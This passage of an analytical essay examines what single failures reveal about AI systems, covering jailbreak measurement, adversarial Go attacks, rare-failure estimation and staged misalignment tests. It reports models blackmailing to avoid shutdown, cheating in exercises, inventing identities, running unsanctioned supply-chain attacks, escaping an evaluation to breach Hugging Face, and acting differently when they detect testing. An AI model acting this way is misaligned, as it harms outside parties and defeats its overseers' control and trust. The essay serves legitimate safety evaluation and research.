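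He also warns against choosing a network by its results in the toy game alone. One defence on ImageNet would be worth using only if at least about 7.1% of inputs were adversarial. A second defence did better than the first on ordinary images and worse under attack, but it was never the best choice, whatever share of inputs was adversarial.

In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, the AI researcher Catherine Olsson (writing as catherio, 2019) separates the two motives in her title. She thinks adversarial examples deserve serious concern but finds most of the usual justifications too literal. She treats the examples as a proof of concept. If a system's safety guarantee depends on its classifier never making an obvious mistake, the guarantee is false and the system is unsafe. This reasoning is sound, but it applies only to systems that need a perfect classifier, which excludes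 a car with a tracker.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives another scientific reason. Networks can beat people on ordinary images, yet small changes to the images can push the networks' accuracy far below that of the least informed person. This suggests that networks and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways, though people who see an image only briefly also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples. A single counterexample can be strong evidence of such a difference. If someone claims that a network recognises cats just as people do, one clear picture of a cat that it labels "guacamole" counts against the claim, however rare such pictures are.

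In a set of slides, Nicholas Carlini (2021), a co-author of the obfuscated-gradients study, urged researchers to attack real systems under realistic threat models. He also wrote, "I don't care if a defense is robust", and explained that he cares whether people learn something new from it.

### Norm-bounded robustness in 2026

In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said of the cat image misclassified as guacamole, "This is not a real threat", but he thinks it points to something fundamental about machine learning. By his count, researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose steadily until 2020, then levelled off over the next four years.

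Carlini also described a defence from a top security conference. Its network classified 92% of ordinary images correctly, and the designers' own attack raised that to 100% on a subset. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's search by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. One bad paper doesn't show that most are bad, so his figures for the best defences matter more.

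Carlini argues that studying attackers is worthwhile even for people who worry only about accidents, because if someone trying to cause a failure can't do it, chance won't either. This holds if the attacker searches thoroughly and covers everything that chance could produce. But an attacker's success doesn't mean that chance would also cause a failure, as the ten-dimensional cube showed.

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the field has since moved to harder problems. With image classifiers, researchers could define the goal as a wrong label, limit the change to each colour value (say, to 8/255), search with gradients and count the errors. With language models, they often can't define success precisely, there is no natural limit on changes to the input, and people still find attacks better than automated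 searches do. The paper accepts two reasons for this research, exposing real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding, and asks researchers to state which one motivates their work.

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Rando and colleagues still call robustness to small, bounded changes largely unsolved. Even the specially trained network in the 2026 verification competition was proven robust on only about two-thirds of its test images, for changes of up to 2/255, a quarter of the size in Rando and colleagues' example.

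Robustness researchers describe robustness in the norm ball as necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary for a classifier that has to withstand every change that preserves an image's meaning, because those changes include tiny ones, but a car can be safe without that robustness.

They also argue that if researchers can't solve carefully limited problems, they have little hope of solving broader ones. This argument is more persuasive for someone who wants a model that never fails under any attack than for someone who has to protect a particular product. Carlini himself suggests that the toy game may have been too hard, because the attacker has full access to the network and controls every pixel. Companies seldom give outsiders that much access, so their problem is easier in that respect, even though their attackers don't have to stay inside a norm ball.

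## What does one harmful answer show about a language model?

Researchers can still define a norm ball around a sentence if a language model only has to classify it. Levy and colleagues tested models that label a text as positive or negative. They generated up to 1,000 versions of each sentence by randomly replacing words with others of similar meaning, then estimated how often the label would change. Here ε limits how far a replacement's meaning may be from the original word's, and a version whose label changes is a counterexample.

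A chatbot doesn't have a short list of labels. People can type anything, and the answer may run to pages. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer anyway. It violates a specification like "the model never gives usable help with X", or more exactly:

for every prompt x and every answer r that the model can give to x, r isn't usable help with X.

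One usable answer refutes this claim, but the claim is so strict that it was probably false already. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and drawing one at random. Unless the developer cuts off the unlikely words, none of these probabilities is zero, so any text, including a harmful answer, has some chance of appearing. A separate filter can block only the harmful answers it recognises.

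The claim is also vague, because nobody has an exact test for "usable help". In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, which produces harmful output but teaches the user nothing.

A single jailbreak does not disprove a looser claim, such as "the model refuses 99% of these requests". Testing that claim requires measuring the model's refusal rate.

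### What does an attack success rate count?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, despite its name, the attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attacker got an answer, not the share of attacks that worked. They add that researchers differ on how many attempts the attacker may make.

One study compared two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The newer method had a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%. But the researchers drew only one answer per request for the older method, while for the newer one they drew 392 and had a program pick the most promising. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one in 392 independent attempts is 98%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the newer method is better.

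Chouldechova and colleagues then tried using no jailbreak. They gave a small version of Llama 2 160 requests from another study, 50 times each, with a setting that makes its choice of words more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the other study had reached 88% with about as many attempts, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a jailbreak's success rate is little evidence that the method itself helps if it isn't clearly higher than the rate from repeating the plain request.

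Two models with the same success rate for single attempts can differ greatly when requests are repeated. Suppose the first model always answers 1% of harmful requests and never answers the rest, while the second has a 1% chance of answering any harmful request on each attempt. Both have a 1% success rate with one attempt per request, but with 392 attempts, the first model's rate is still 1% and the second's is 98%.

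The choice of requests matters as well. One of the 160 requests was for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable reading of the rules. The study reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for the ten requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of those ten, and they considered seven borderline and two harmless.

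A screenshot of one harmful answer usually doesn't show how many attempts came before it or what settings the person used. It can still be useful as what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", an example of something the model can do. They exempt testers who only want such an example from their criticism.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Researchers often have another language model judge the answers, because reading thousands of them is slow. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is

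tα + f(1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The reported rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each model. This happens if t is 0.9 and f is 0.3 for the first model, and t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for the second.

Judge errors matter most when real successes are rare. If 1% of attempts really succeed, and the judge flags 90% of those successes and 5% of the failures, the reported success rate is 5.9%, and about 85% of the reported successes are false alarms. Someone who picks a reported success to publish without reading it closely will probably publish a harmless answer.

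Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured these errors. They collected 1,361 answers from four models under 17 jailbreak methods, and five people scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). They then compared each answer's median score with the scores from automatic judges, including their own, StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT gives a refusal 0 and any other answer the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing.

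| Judge | Average score minus people's score | Agreement with people's ranking of jailbreak methods |
|---|---|---|
| Search for phrases of refusal | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked whether the chatbot refused | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

In the last column, 1 means the same ranking and −1 means the reverse ranking. Searching for refusal phrases counts every answer without one as a success, including nonsense, and it tended to rank the worse methods higher.

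Better judges have since appeared, but the choice of judge still matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judging methods that run on the same language model and finds that they differ substantially in how well they agree with people. StrongREJECT did well, and JADES, which splits each request into smaller criteria, did best.

Rando and colleagues also describe how a chatbot can get a perfect score however many harmful answers it gives. This happens if the developer filters its answers with the same judge that researchers use to score them, because every harmful answer that gets through is one the judge has labeled harmless.

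### Was the answer any use?

One team claimed that a jailbreak method had a 43% success rate against GPT-4. As evidence, the team printed the start of an answer that seemed to give instructions for building a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the test and read whole answers, they found them mostly empty or incoherent, with nothing anyone could act on. A screenshot of only the first few lines of an answer can mislead in the same way.

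A high StrongREJECT score doesn't show that an attacker gained much either. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the answers would do no harm. A model that scores 1 has broken its developer's rules, but it may have saved the attacker only an hour of work.

Judging truly dangerous answers takes experts, and even they may not know how well the model would have answered without any safeguards. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or trained versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse school mathematics or multiple-choice biology, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked whether the answers were correct. If b is the share of questions that the model gets right without restrictions, and j is the share it gets right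 among those it answers after a jailbreak, the "jailbreak tax" is

(b − j) / b.

The 70-billion-parameter version normally got 93.9% of the mathematics questions right. One jailbreak had a tax of 91%, meaning it cut accuracy by that proportion, to about 8%. Other methods barely reduced accuracy, and there was no clear link between how often a method got an answer and how good the answers were. A method that gets an answer 99% of the time with a 91% tax would yield about eight correct answers per 100 questions, while one that gets an answer only half the time with no tax would yield about 47.

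The team also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, without adding any restrictions. They reworded the mathematics questions to be about topics such as bombs, and the model's own safety training made it refuse 93% of them. Two jailbreak methods got an answer more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%.

As models have improved, it has become harder to dismiss jailbreak reports on the grounds, once supported by these results, that the answers aren't much good anyway. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them five sets of multiple-choice science questions. On average, the jailbreaks reduced performance by 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, and by 7.7% for Opus 4.6, the most capable, when it could reason at length. Under the strongest attack, Opus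 4.6's performance fell by only 2%.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size when they compared three versions of Llama 3.1, so the trend may not hold for every family of models. Multiple-choice questions may also understate the jailbreak tax on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, nevertheless recommend that developers stop relying on the tax when they argue that a model is safe.

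### Forecasting answers too rare to test for

A developer may test a thousand prompts before release, and users may then send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate how a model will behave across the larger number. It relies on each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour in one test may still have a probability of one in a million or one in 50, and that difference informs the estimate.

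1. Draw a sample of prompts, say 1,000, of the kind that the model will receive in use.

2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each prompt. The cheap way is to write out one harmful answer and compute how likely the model is to produce exactly that text. The expensive way is to draw many answers and count.

3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.

4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least as high.

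5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. This gives the highest probability to expect among n prompts.

The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, implies that the top scores will follow such a line if they come from one common type of distribution. The logarithm of p then shrinks in magnitude by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, the base-10 logarithm goes from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third at every step.

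| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answer, but a user who found the worst of 100,000 prompts would need only about 60 attempts to get one.

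To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

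They also forecast the chance that a model gives at least one harmful answer when it answers each of n prompts once. This chance can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these tests counted only one exact wording as harmful, so they missed answers that gave the same information in other words. A smaller test sampled whole answers and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases in that test, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. An answer that contains the keyword may still not be usable.

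The largest forecasts covered 500,000 prompts, far fewer than a popular service handles in a day. The method also assumes that prompts in use resemble those in the test. Attackers who study the model and change their prompts break that assumption, so the forecast is better suited to ordinary users and to attackers who don't adapt. By contrast, Jones and colleagues note that searching directly for the worst prompt can turn up failures too rare ever to occur in use.

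### One answer or a method that works on many questions

Someone planning a complicated crime may need correct answers to dozens of questions, and a jailbreak that works for only one of them leaves the rest unanswered. A universal jailbreak, which works for nearly any question, gives the attacker most of what an unrestricted model would.

This difference was central to a dispute in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards of Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had released days earlier. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

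Anthropic's statement, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), says that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which it describes as a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities". It concedes that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrower jailbreaks and that someone will probably find a universal one. Anthropic therefore tries to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive to produce, and monitors use so that it can stop those that succeed. A single narrow jailbreak doesn't refute any of these claims.

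Fable 5 identified several software flaws when its safeguards were bypassed, and wrote code to exploit one of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that less capable models found the same flaws and every model tested could reproduce the exploit. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

That comparison is good evidence that this demonstration gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about the bypass method, which might also work on hard flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Testing other models on the easy flaws can't rule this out. Anthropic was also defending its own product. It says the government's letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of anything worse.

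Anthropic has since drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Quartz (2026) lists its four measures: capability gain, breadth of capability gain, ease of weaponization, and discoverability. One answer may be enough to judge the capability gain, if an expert compares it with what other models and the internet provide. Judging breadth takes many questions. If a method works on one question drawn at random from a set, a tester can be 95% confident only that it works on at least 5% of the set. If it works on all of 20 randomly drawn questions, that minimum rises to 86%. These figures assume the questions are chosen at random, which people who post screenshots don't usually do.

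What a harmful answer shows also depends on which safeguard failed. After a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny posted an alleged bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence that anyone had got dangerous content past its strongest safeguards. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* distinguishes talking a model out of a refusal from defeating the separate filter that checks for the most dangerous content. A screenshot may look the same in either case.

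If every current model has narrow jailbreaks, finding one in a particular model is little evidence that the model is unsafe. A usable answer that no other source provides, or a method that keeps working on new questions, is much stronger evidence.

### When a low average hides a reliable failure

The reverse mistake is to conclude that a model is safe because most attacks on it fail. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o with all 313 of their requests. Only six methods had an average score above 0.3, and the best reached 0.74. But when the team took the most successful method for each request, the average was 0.95. A real attacker would have to recognise the best answer without the team's judge, so 0.95 somewhat overstates what a persistent attacker could get, but it is still closer than the average over all 37 methods.

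Zhu and colleagues reported starker results in 2026. They put 25 harmful biology requests to three Claude models protected by filters. Most jailbreaks almost never got past the filters, but the strongest did so for 92% to 100% of the requests and lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Averaging over all the methods would give a reassuring but misleading number.

A failure can also be narrow but reliable. Suppose a method works every time on three of 1,000 dangerous requests and never on the others. Its average success rate is 0.3%, but anyone who wants one of those three answers gets it on the first attempt. Whether that is serious depends on what the three answers contain.

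Researchers can keep such cases visible by reporting both the average and the number of prompts that succeed more than, say, half the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast this number, for prompts so rare that none appeared in the test. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about six on average.

A known method can sometimes work even after a developer blocks it. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 stops the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless programming requests. Someone who keeps trying might still get through, unless Anthropic's monitoring stops them first.

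## What do arguments about AI risk infer from single failures?

A jailbreak is a failure of a model that people already use. Many writers on AI risk worry more about future systems that could do far more damage and might not do what their developers intend. Nobody can test those systems yet, so these writers argue from the failures of current ones.

### Does a loss at Go show that a program has the wrong goals?

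In the board game Go, two players place stones and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat KataGo. The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position, but it couldn't see the network's internal numbers and could only make legal moves.

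Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo was using, it got no points for an area that still contained any of the attacker's stones. People usually agree to remove hopeless stones before counting. The trick worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo when it didn't look ahead.

The team then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group and captures the whole ring. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't look ahead, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against KataGo without the passing fix, the attacker won 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. Human experts learned the trick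 and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

This failure is more serious than misclassifying an altered photograph, because the attacker uses only legal moves, wins the whole game, and can do it again.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether KataGo could be defended. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training. The team also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. They then trained new attackers against the defended versions.

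| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | A trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with more positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
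| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

Each defence worked against the attacks it had been trained on. The separately trained attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing used for the defender. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program around a different type of network, and ring attacks beat it too.

An argument from these results to the danger of advanced AI might run as follows.

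1. KataGo is better at Go than any human, yet it loses to a strategy that amateurs can beat.
2. A program that had learned what its designers meant it to learn wouldn't lose this way.
3. Developers train more general AI systems in similar ways, so those systems probably haven't learned what their designers meant either.
4. A powerful system that hasn't learned what its designers meant will pursue goals that they don't want.

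Tseng and colleagues support the second step when they write that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". Their evidence is good. In the nine rounds, the defender quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time, then lost to a variation that people find no harder to handle. It seems to have learned particular rings without learning what they have in common.

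The third step, from KataGo to other systems, is weaker. Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, so they infer that "a broad swathe of other systems will be vulnerable". But Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore certain positions. If they are right, a system that learns in another way may not share this weakness, though it may have others, as the language models and image classifiers in earlier experiments do.

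Neither paper takes the fourth step, and the Go results don't support it. KataGo loses because it misevaluates whether the ring is safe, but its moves are still aimed at winning. A program with the wrong goal would evaluate the position correctly and then choose moves that lead to some other outcome. The passing trick is harder to classify. KataGo played as if the attacker's stones didn't count, which could be a mistake about the rules or a slightly different goal, and more games of the same kind wouldn't show which.

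The Go results bear on goals indirectly. Developers often train a language model by having another network score its answers. Like the attacker at Go, the model tries things against a fixed network, and training reinforces whatever scores well. If the scoring network has errors like KataGo's, training may find them and reward behavior that nobody wanted. The ring attack shows that such a search can find an error it can reliably exploit, even in a very strong network. But this only explains how a system might acquire bad goals, and one would still have to examine the trained system to find out whether it had.

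### When one failure would be too many

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), distinguishes low-stakes from high-stakes settings. In a low-stakes setting, an AI can do serious damage only through a large number of decisions, so developers can keep collecting its mistakes and retraining it. Suppose a program sorts parcels and each misrouted parcel costs the company $10. If the company notices and fixes each new kind of error within 2,000 parcels, that kind of error can't cost more than $20,000.

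In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do irreparable damage before anyone can retrain the system. For example, an AI could seize control of important resources before people have time to react. Christiano introduced the low-stakes setting as a simpler problem to work on first, and didn't claim that real systems would stay within it.

Some people conclude that in a high-stakes setting it matters only whether a failure exists. Hilton (2024), in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a post about ARC's research, comes close to this in saying that a single suggestion leading to needless harm on a large scale would be a catastrophe, even from an AI assistant that is generally safe. As an argument, this becomes:

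1. A single decision by this system could cause a catastrophe.
2. At least one input leads the system to make such a decision.
3. So the system will probably cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a failing input does no harm if the system never receives it. High stakes make each failure worse without making it more likely. The argument also needs the premise that the input will arise in use or that someone will look for it. Hilton's post addresses this, since it is about estimating how probable such events are.

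Heavy use is one reason to believe the missing premise. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, write that when people query models billions of times a day, "even rare worst-case behaviors will occur". But one counterexample is compatible with a probability of one in a billion per query or one in 10^15. At a billion queries a day, a behavior with the first probability would occur about once a day, and one with the second would occur about once in 2,700 years.

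The inputs a system receives may also change. Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that failures too rare to find by sampling can become much more common when it meets new conditions. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so its failure does not depend on chance. This is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but pursues other goals when it recognises an opportunity.

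That example assumes the missing premise, though. If a model is waiting for a particular sign, it is not reassuring that the sign rarely appears in tests. But an ordinary counterexample, such as an odd string of characters that makes a model give a dangerous answer, is little evidence that the model is waiting for anything.

The argument is stronger as a criticism of testing. Suppose a system will make a trillion high-stakes decisions, and people would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance that any of them causes a catastrophe. The probability of failure per decision must be below about one in 10^18, and no one can run enough random tests to show that. A proof that no failing input exists would be enough, but a single counterexample rules out such a proof. The developers then need some other way to show that the probability is small enough.

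### Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

ARC has been looking for one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, reduce the problem to a simple form. Let M be a language model that reads a text x and outputs the single next token (a word or part of a word) that it considers most likely. Let D be a distribution of texts and t a particular token. The task is to estimate

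p = Pr(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D.

As with other rare failures, random sampling helps little, because t will usually not appear in a sample of n texts when p is much smaller than 1/n.

In their slides, Wu and Hilton contrast this task with adversarial training, which uses only the failing inputs that developers have found. An estimate of p also covers failing inputs that nobody has found. In principle, developers could then train the model to make p smaller.

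A small p can also limit the risk under new conditions. If the inputs change so that no text becomes more than k times as likely as it was under D, the probability of failure rises to at most k × p. In the 2032 example, suppose that one text in 100 million drawn from D makes it clear that the year is 2032, and that the model fails on all of those texts and no others, so p is one in 100 million. Once every text comes from 2032, k is 100 million and the model fails every time. An estimate of p would have to be far below one in 100 million to be reassuring. If D contains no such texts, p is zero and estimating it would not reveal these failures.

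Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method on small models with one to four layers. Importance sampling here involves searching for texts that make the model produce the token. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary texts, fits a probability distribution to its internal scores and uses that to estimate how often the model would produce the token, so it doesn't need an example of the failure. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

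ARC is interested in methods that don't rely on running the model on particular inputs, because a deceptively aligned model might respond only to a sign that testers can't guess or fake, and a search for failing inputs would then find nothing. In the experiments, however, that kind of method did worse. ARC's later post *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of finding an algorithm that uses a detailed explanation of a network's structure to estimate its average behavior. ARC concedes there that in full generality such an algorithm can at best match sampling.

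A newer paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), targets smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using a method much like the multi-level splitting used for collision specifications. It too estimates how often a model ranks one chosen token highest. A catastrophe would probably take many steps and could happen in many ways, so nobody can yet calculate its probability, which the argument about high stakes requires.

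### Blackmail in an invented company

Researchers can also study dangerous behavior by staging a situation in which it might occur. Anthropic did this with 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In the best-known scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company and learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. The designers recorded whether the model threatened to reveal the affair, and left it few other ways to avoid the shutdown.

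In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Anthropic wrote that models from every major developer it tested "showed at least some willingness to engage in harmful behaviors" of the kind companies fear from disloyal employees. It also said it knew of no such case in real use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces both passages as material for a study of how people react to such wording.

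Others may go further and reason like this:

1. In a staged scenario, the model chose to do harm.
2. Models behave in real use as they do in staged scenarios.
3. So we should expect models to do such harm in real use.

Even if the second premise is true, the conclusion leaves out how often the situation arises. For one kind of situation S and one harmful behavior B, the probability of harm in a given deployment is

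P(S) × P(B | S),

where P(B | S) is the probability of the behavior once the situation has arisen. The 96% is an estimate of P(B | S) for a single invented situation. If that situation came up in one deployment in a million, about one deployment in a million would end in blackmail. If a different model did it only 1% of the time, but met the situation in one deployment in 1,000, the figure would be ten times higher.

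The second premise is also doubtful. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it said it believed the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it said it was being tested. This suggests that a model may look safer than it is when it recognises a test. But the researchers didn't control which runs fell into which group, and the model's statements about its beliefs may be wrong, so the comparison can't show what it would do in a real company.

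*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (secretly and strategically pursuing unwanted goals) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They find that researchers in both fields attribute human traits too readily, rely too much on anecdotes and description, and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for.

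Ape language research shows why anecdotes can mislead. A chimpanzee called Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have been naming the water and then the bird, though some people took the signs as a new name for the animal. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, later reviewed video recordings and found that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed. The striking examples had come from long sessions in which most signs meant little.

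The blackmail study reports rates over 100 runs, which answers the complaint that it is an anecdote, but only for the one scenario it tested. Even another thousand runs of that scenario wouldn't show how the designers arrived at it, or what the rate would be if they changed the details. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that a model would never blackmail anyone, and a company that had relied on that claim would need to reconsider. But refuting that claim doesn't support the third step of the argument.

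AISI has since published the kind of figures its own researchers asked for. It tested five models for cheating, such as taking prohibited shortcuts, in cybersecurity exercises. According to The Decoder, all five cheated, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Because these are rates across runs of ordinary exercises, they support a much firmer claim about those exercises than a hand-picked transcript would.

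### A rate measured in a simulation

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reports a more serious behavior. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and AISI recorded whether it attacked targets outside that task. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI also turned off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

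GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others will install) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

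GPT-5.5's count of zero attacks calls for some caution because AISI gave it a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. A model with Sol's attack rate of 6.3% would have a 5% chance of making no attacks in 46 runs.

The 29.2% also depends on details of the simulation. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of these attacks. According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

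However, OpenAI says, based on its own tests, that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security company Socket, gives figures from one of OpenAI's simulations.

| Simulation | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: runs with a completed supply-chain attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |
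| OpenAI: serious flags, with 54,218 tasks for Astra | 34 | 73 |

Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack in AISI's simulation, but had fewer than half as many serious flags in OpenAI's. Both results can be right, because AISI built its scenarios around recent incidents in which models had attacked outside targets, while OpenAI's 54,218 tasks produced only about one serious flag per 1,600 for Astra. AISI's figure is more concerning for a company that wants to use Astra for security testing, and OpenAI's may be more informative for one that wants it for other work. Neither figure measures how often Astra would attack someone in use, which also depends on the safeguards that AISI had switched off.

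### Attacks on real systems

By the time of AISI's report, models had attacked real organisations. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. It said they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

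The breach is much stronger evidence of danger than a staged scenario, because the situation actually arose and the errors reached a real system. It shows that OpenAI's precautions at the time were not enough to contain its agents. But it doesn't establish a failure rate, which would require knowing how many similar evaluations ended without a breach. The 700 agents can't count as 700 independent failures, because they exchanged messages and worked together.

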